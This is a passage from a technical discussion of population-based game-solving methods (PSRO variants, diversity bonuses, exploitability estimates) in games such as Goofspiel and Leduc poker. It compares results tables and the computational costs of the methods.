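| Uniform | 0.500 ± 0.048 | 0.554 ± 0.048 | 0.230 ± 0.001 | 0.149 ± 0.021 |

After 19.2 million steps, enough to add about eight policies, the bonus had made the average worse under all four rules. This fits Huang and colleagues' objection. After 153.6 million steps, PSD-PSRO had the lower average under three rules but the higher one under the equilibrium rule.

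The late gains are clearest for uniform and PRD. With AlphaRank, the difference is smaller than the spread of the PSRO runs, and PSD-PSRO was still behind at the previous measurement. Even with the uniform rule, the lead switched several times. The experiment also tested only one bonus weight in this game, 0.03, and a different one might have helped PSD-PSRO.

Selection made a bigger difference:

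| Method | 19.2 million steps | 57.6 million steps | 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 ± 0.062 | 0.150 ± 0.030 | 0.046 ± 0.016 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 ± 0.048 | 0.218 ± 0.083 | 0.191 ± 0.061 |
| NeuPL with AlphaRank | 0.244 ± 0.011 | 0.209 ± 0.021 | 0.132 ± 0.041 |

Global PSRO needed 57.6 million steps to reach the exploitability that the best version of PSD-PSRO reached after 153.6 million. NeuPL, which also keeps its whole population in one network, was ahead at the start, so sharing a network may explain some of Global PSRO's early progress. It does not explain Global PSRO's final lead, because all four versions of NeuPL ended with an exploitability of 0.132 or higher.

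These values are estimates with visible errors. Global PSRO's average rose from 0.056 to 0.084 between 76.8 and 96 million steps, although true population exploitability cannot rise when a population only grows. The final gap between Global PSRO and the other methods is larger than that rise, but Zhang and colleagues estimated it with the same kind of trained attacker that Global PSRO uses for selection. If such attackers tend to miss a weakness, both the algorithm and the test will miss it.

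Global PSRO also had lower population exploitability than ordinary PSRO in Leduc poker and a small version of Liar's Dice, where exact calculation was feasible. In Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, PSRO with the equilibrium rule sometimes did slightly better. The table covers most of such a small game after a few additions, so selection can't help much.

### Diversity as a source of candidates

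Global PSRO also relies on variety, because it selects from different candidates. Performance dropped sharply when Zhang and colleagues reduced the pool to the one reply that ordinary PSRO would train, and also when they kept the varied pool but chose a candidate at random. Variety therefore helped only when useful candidates were deliberately selected.

They then added the PSD bonus to the training of candidates, with weights drawn at random between 0 and 0.1. This improved Global PSRO overall, with the largest gain in Leduc poker. The gains in other games were smaller or inconsistent.

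The earlier game with R′, P′ and S′ shows how a bonus can help selection. While the second player's population contains only rock and paper, P′ beats everything in it, so P′ is a best response to every mixture and ordinary training will not produce S′. Suppose a sampled mixture plays paper 90% of the time. P′ scores 1 against it and S′ scores 0.8, but S′ also earns a bonus of about 4.6λ for being new. S′ therefore scores higher on the training objective when λ is above about 0.043.

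Selection then keeps S′, because S′ raises the first player's guarantee from 1/5 to 1/3. Selection would reject ordinary paper, on which PSD-PSRO earlier wasted a round. The weight on the bonus matters less when a bad candidate wastes only its share of the training.

### What the extra games cost

Another drawback of response diversity is that it requires the table of results. The four-player example in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, by Liu and colleagues, showed how many games filling that table can take. The number falls quickly with fewer players. On the same assumptions, the newest policies add 271,000 games with three players and 19,000 with two. The two-player figure is about twice the number of games that training a policy usually takes.

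The computation needed for the table also depends on how precise it has to be. Zhang and colleagues used 120,000 steps to measure each new policy's results in 13-card Goofspiel and 2.4 million to train it, so the table added only 5% to the training steps. The PSD bonus doesn't need the table, but PSD-PSRO still uses one to compute its meta-strategy.

Liu and colleagues' own method avoids the separate games by building a rough table from training results. It also keeps only 30 policies, dropping a weak one whenever it adds a new one, so each remaining opponent gets more training games. Ordinary PSRO took 1.8 times as long in two-player Goofspiel and 6.2 times as long with three players, and it performed worse in both. Adding the PSD bonus to the new method helped in Leduc poker but not in Goofspiel.

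Results in Leduc poker, where diversity has helped most, may not carry over to larger games. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain that playing Leduc well requires precise probabilities in a few states that recur often. In a large game, an agent has to play well in a vast number of states it never visited in training.

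Rudolph and colleagues therefore wrote programs to calculate exact exploitability in five games with millions of states and compared seven learning methods in 7,000 training runs. PSRO did not outperform self-play with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, or with two similar methods. They suggest that self-play had looked worse in earlier studies partly because researchers had tuned it badly, for example by giving too little reward for randomness. They did not test diversity bonuses or Global PSRO, but their results mean that beating ordinary PSRO is not enough to show that a population is the best use of the available training games.

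### When the attacker misses the exploit

A policy that known opponents can barely exploit may still be highly exploitable by an undiscovered one. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, distinguish exploitability by the policies discovered so far from exploitability by any policy in the game. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population contains only rock and paper, always playing paper scores 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second. Their method gives each new policy the weight it would have had if it had been available from the start. They prove that this lowers exploitability by discovered policies as training continues, provided that adding policies does not change the weights too much. The proof does not cover policies that remain undiscovered.

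Global PSRO aims at the stricter measure because its attacker may use any policy, but in practice the attacker is limited to what it learns. In 13-card Goofspiel, the 16 cases share 2.4 million steps of attacker training, or about 150,000 each. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the estimates with exact values in four smaller games, results improved only modestly, so the training was enough there. But the weaknesses in those games may be easy to find.

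In the earlier ten-move game, 150,000 steps would give an attacker 15,000 attempts. Even if it moved at random throughout, it would have only a 22% chance of playing the winning sequence at least once. If no attacker finds the sequence, a candidate that corrects the victim's blunder looks no better than one that repeats it. The correction for weak attackers does not help, because it compares each attacker with the earlier estimate, which would not have reflected the blunder either.
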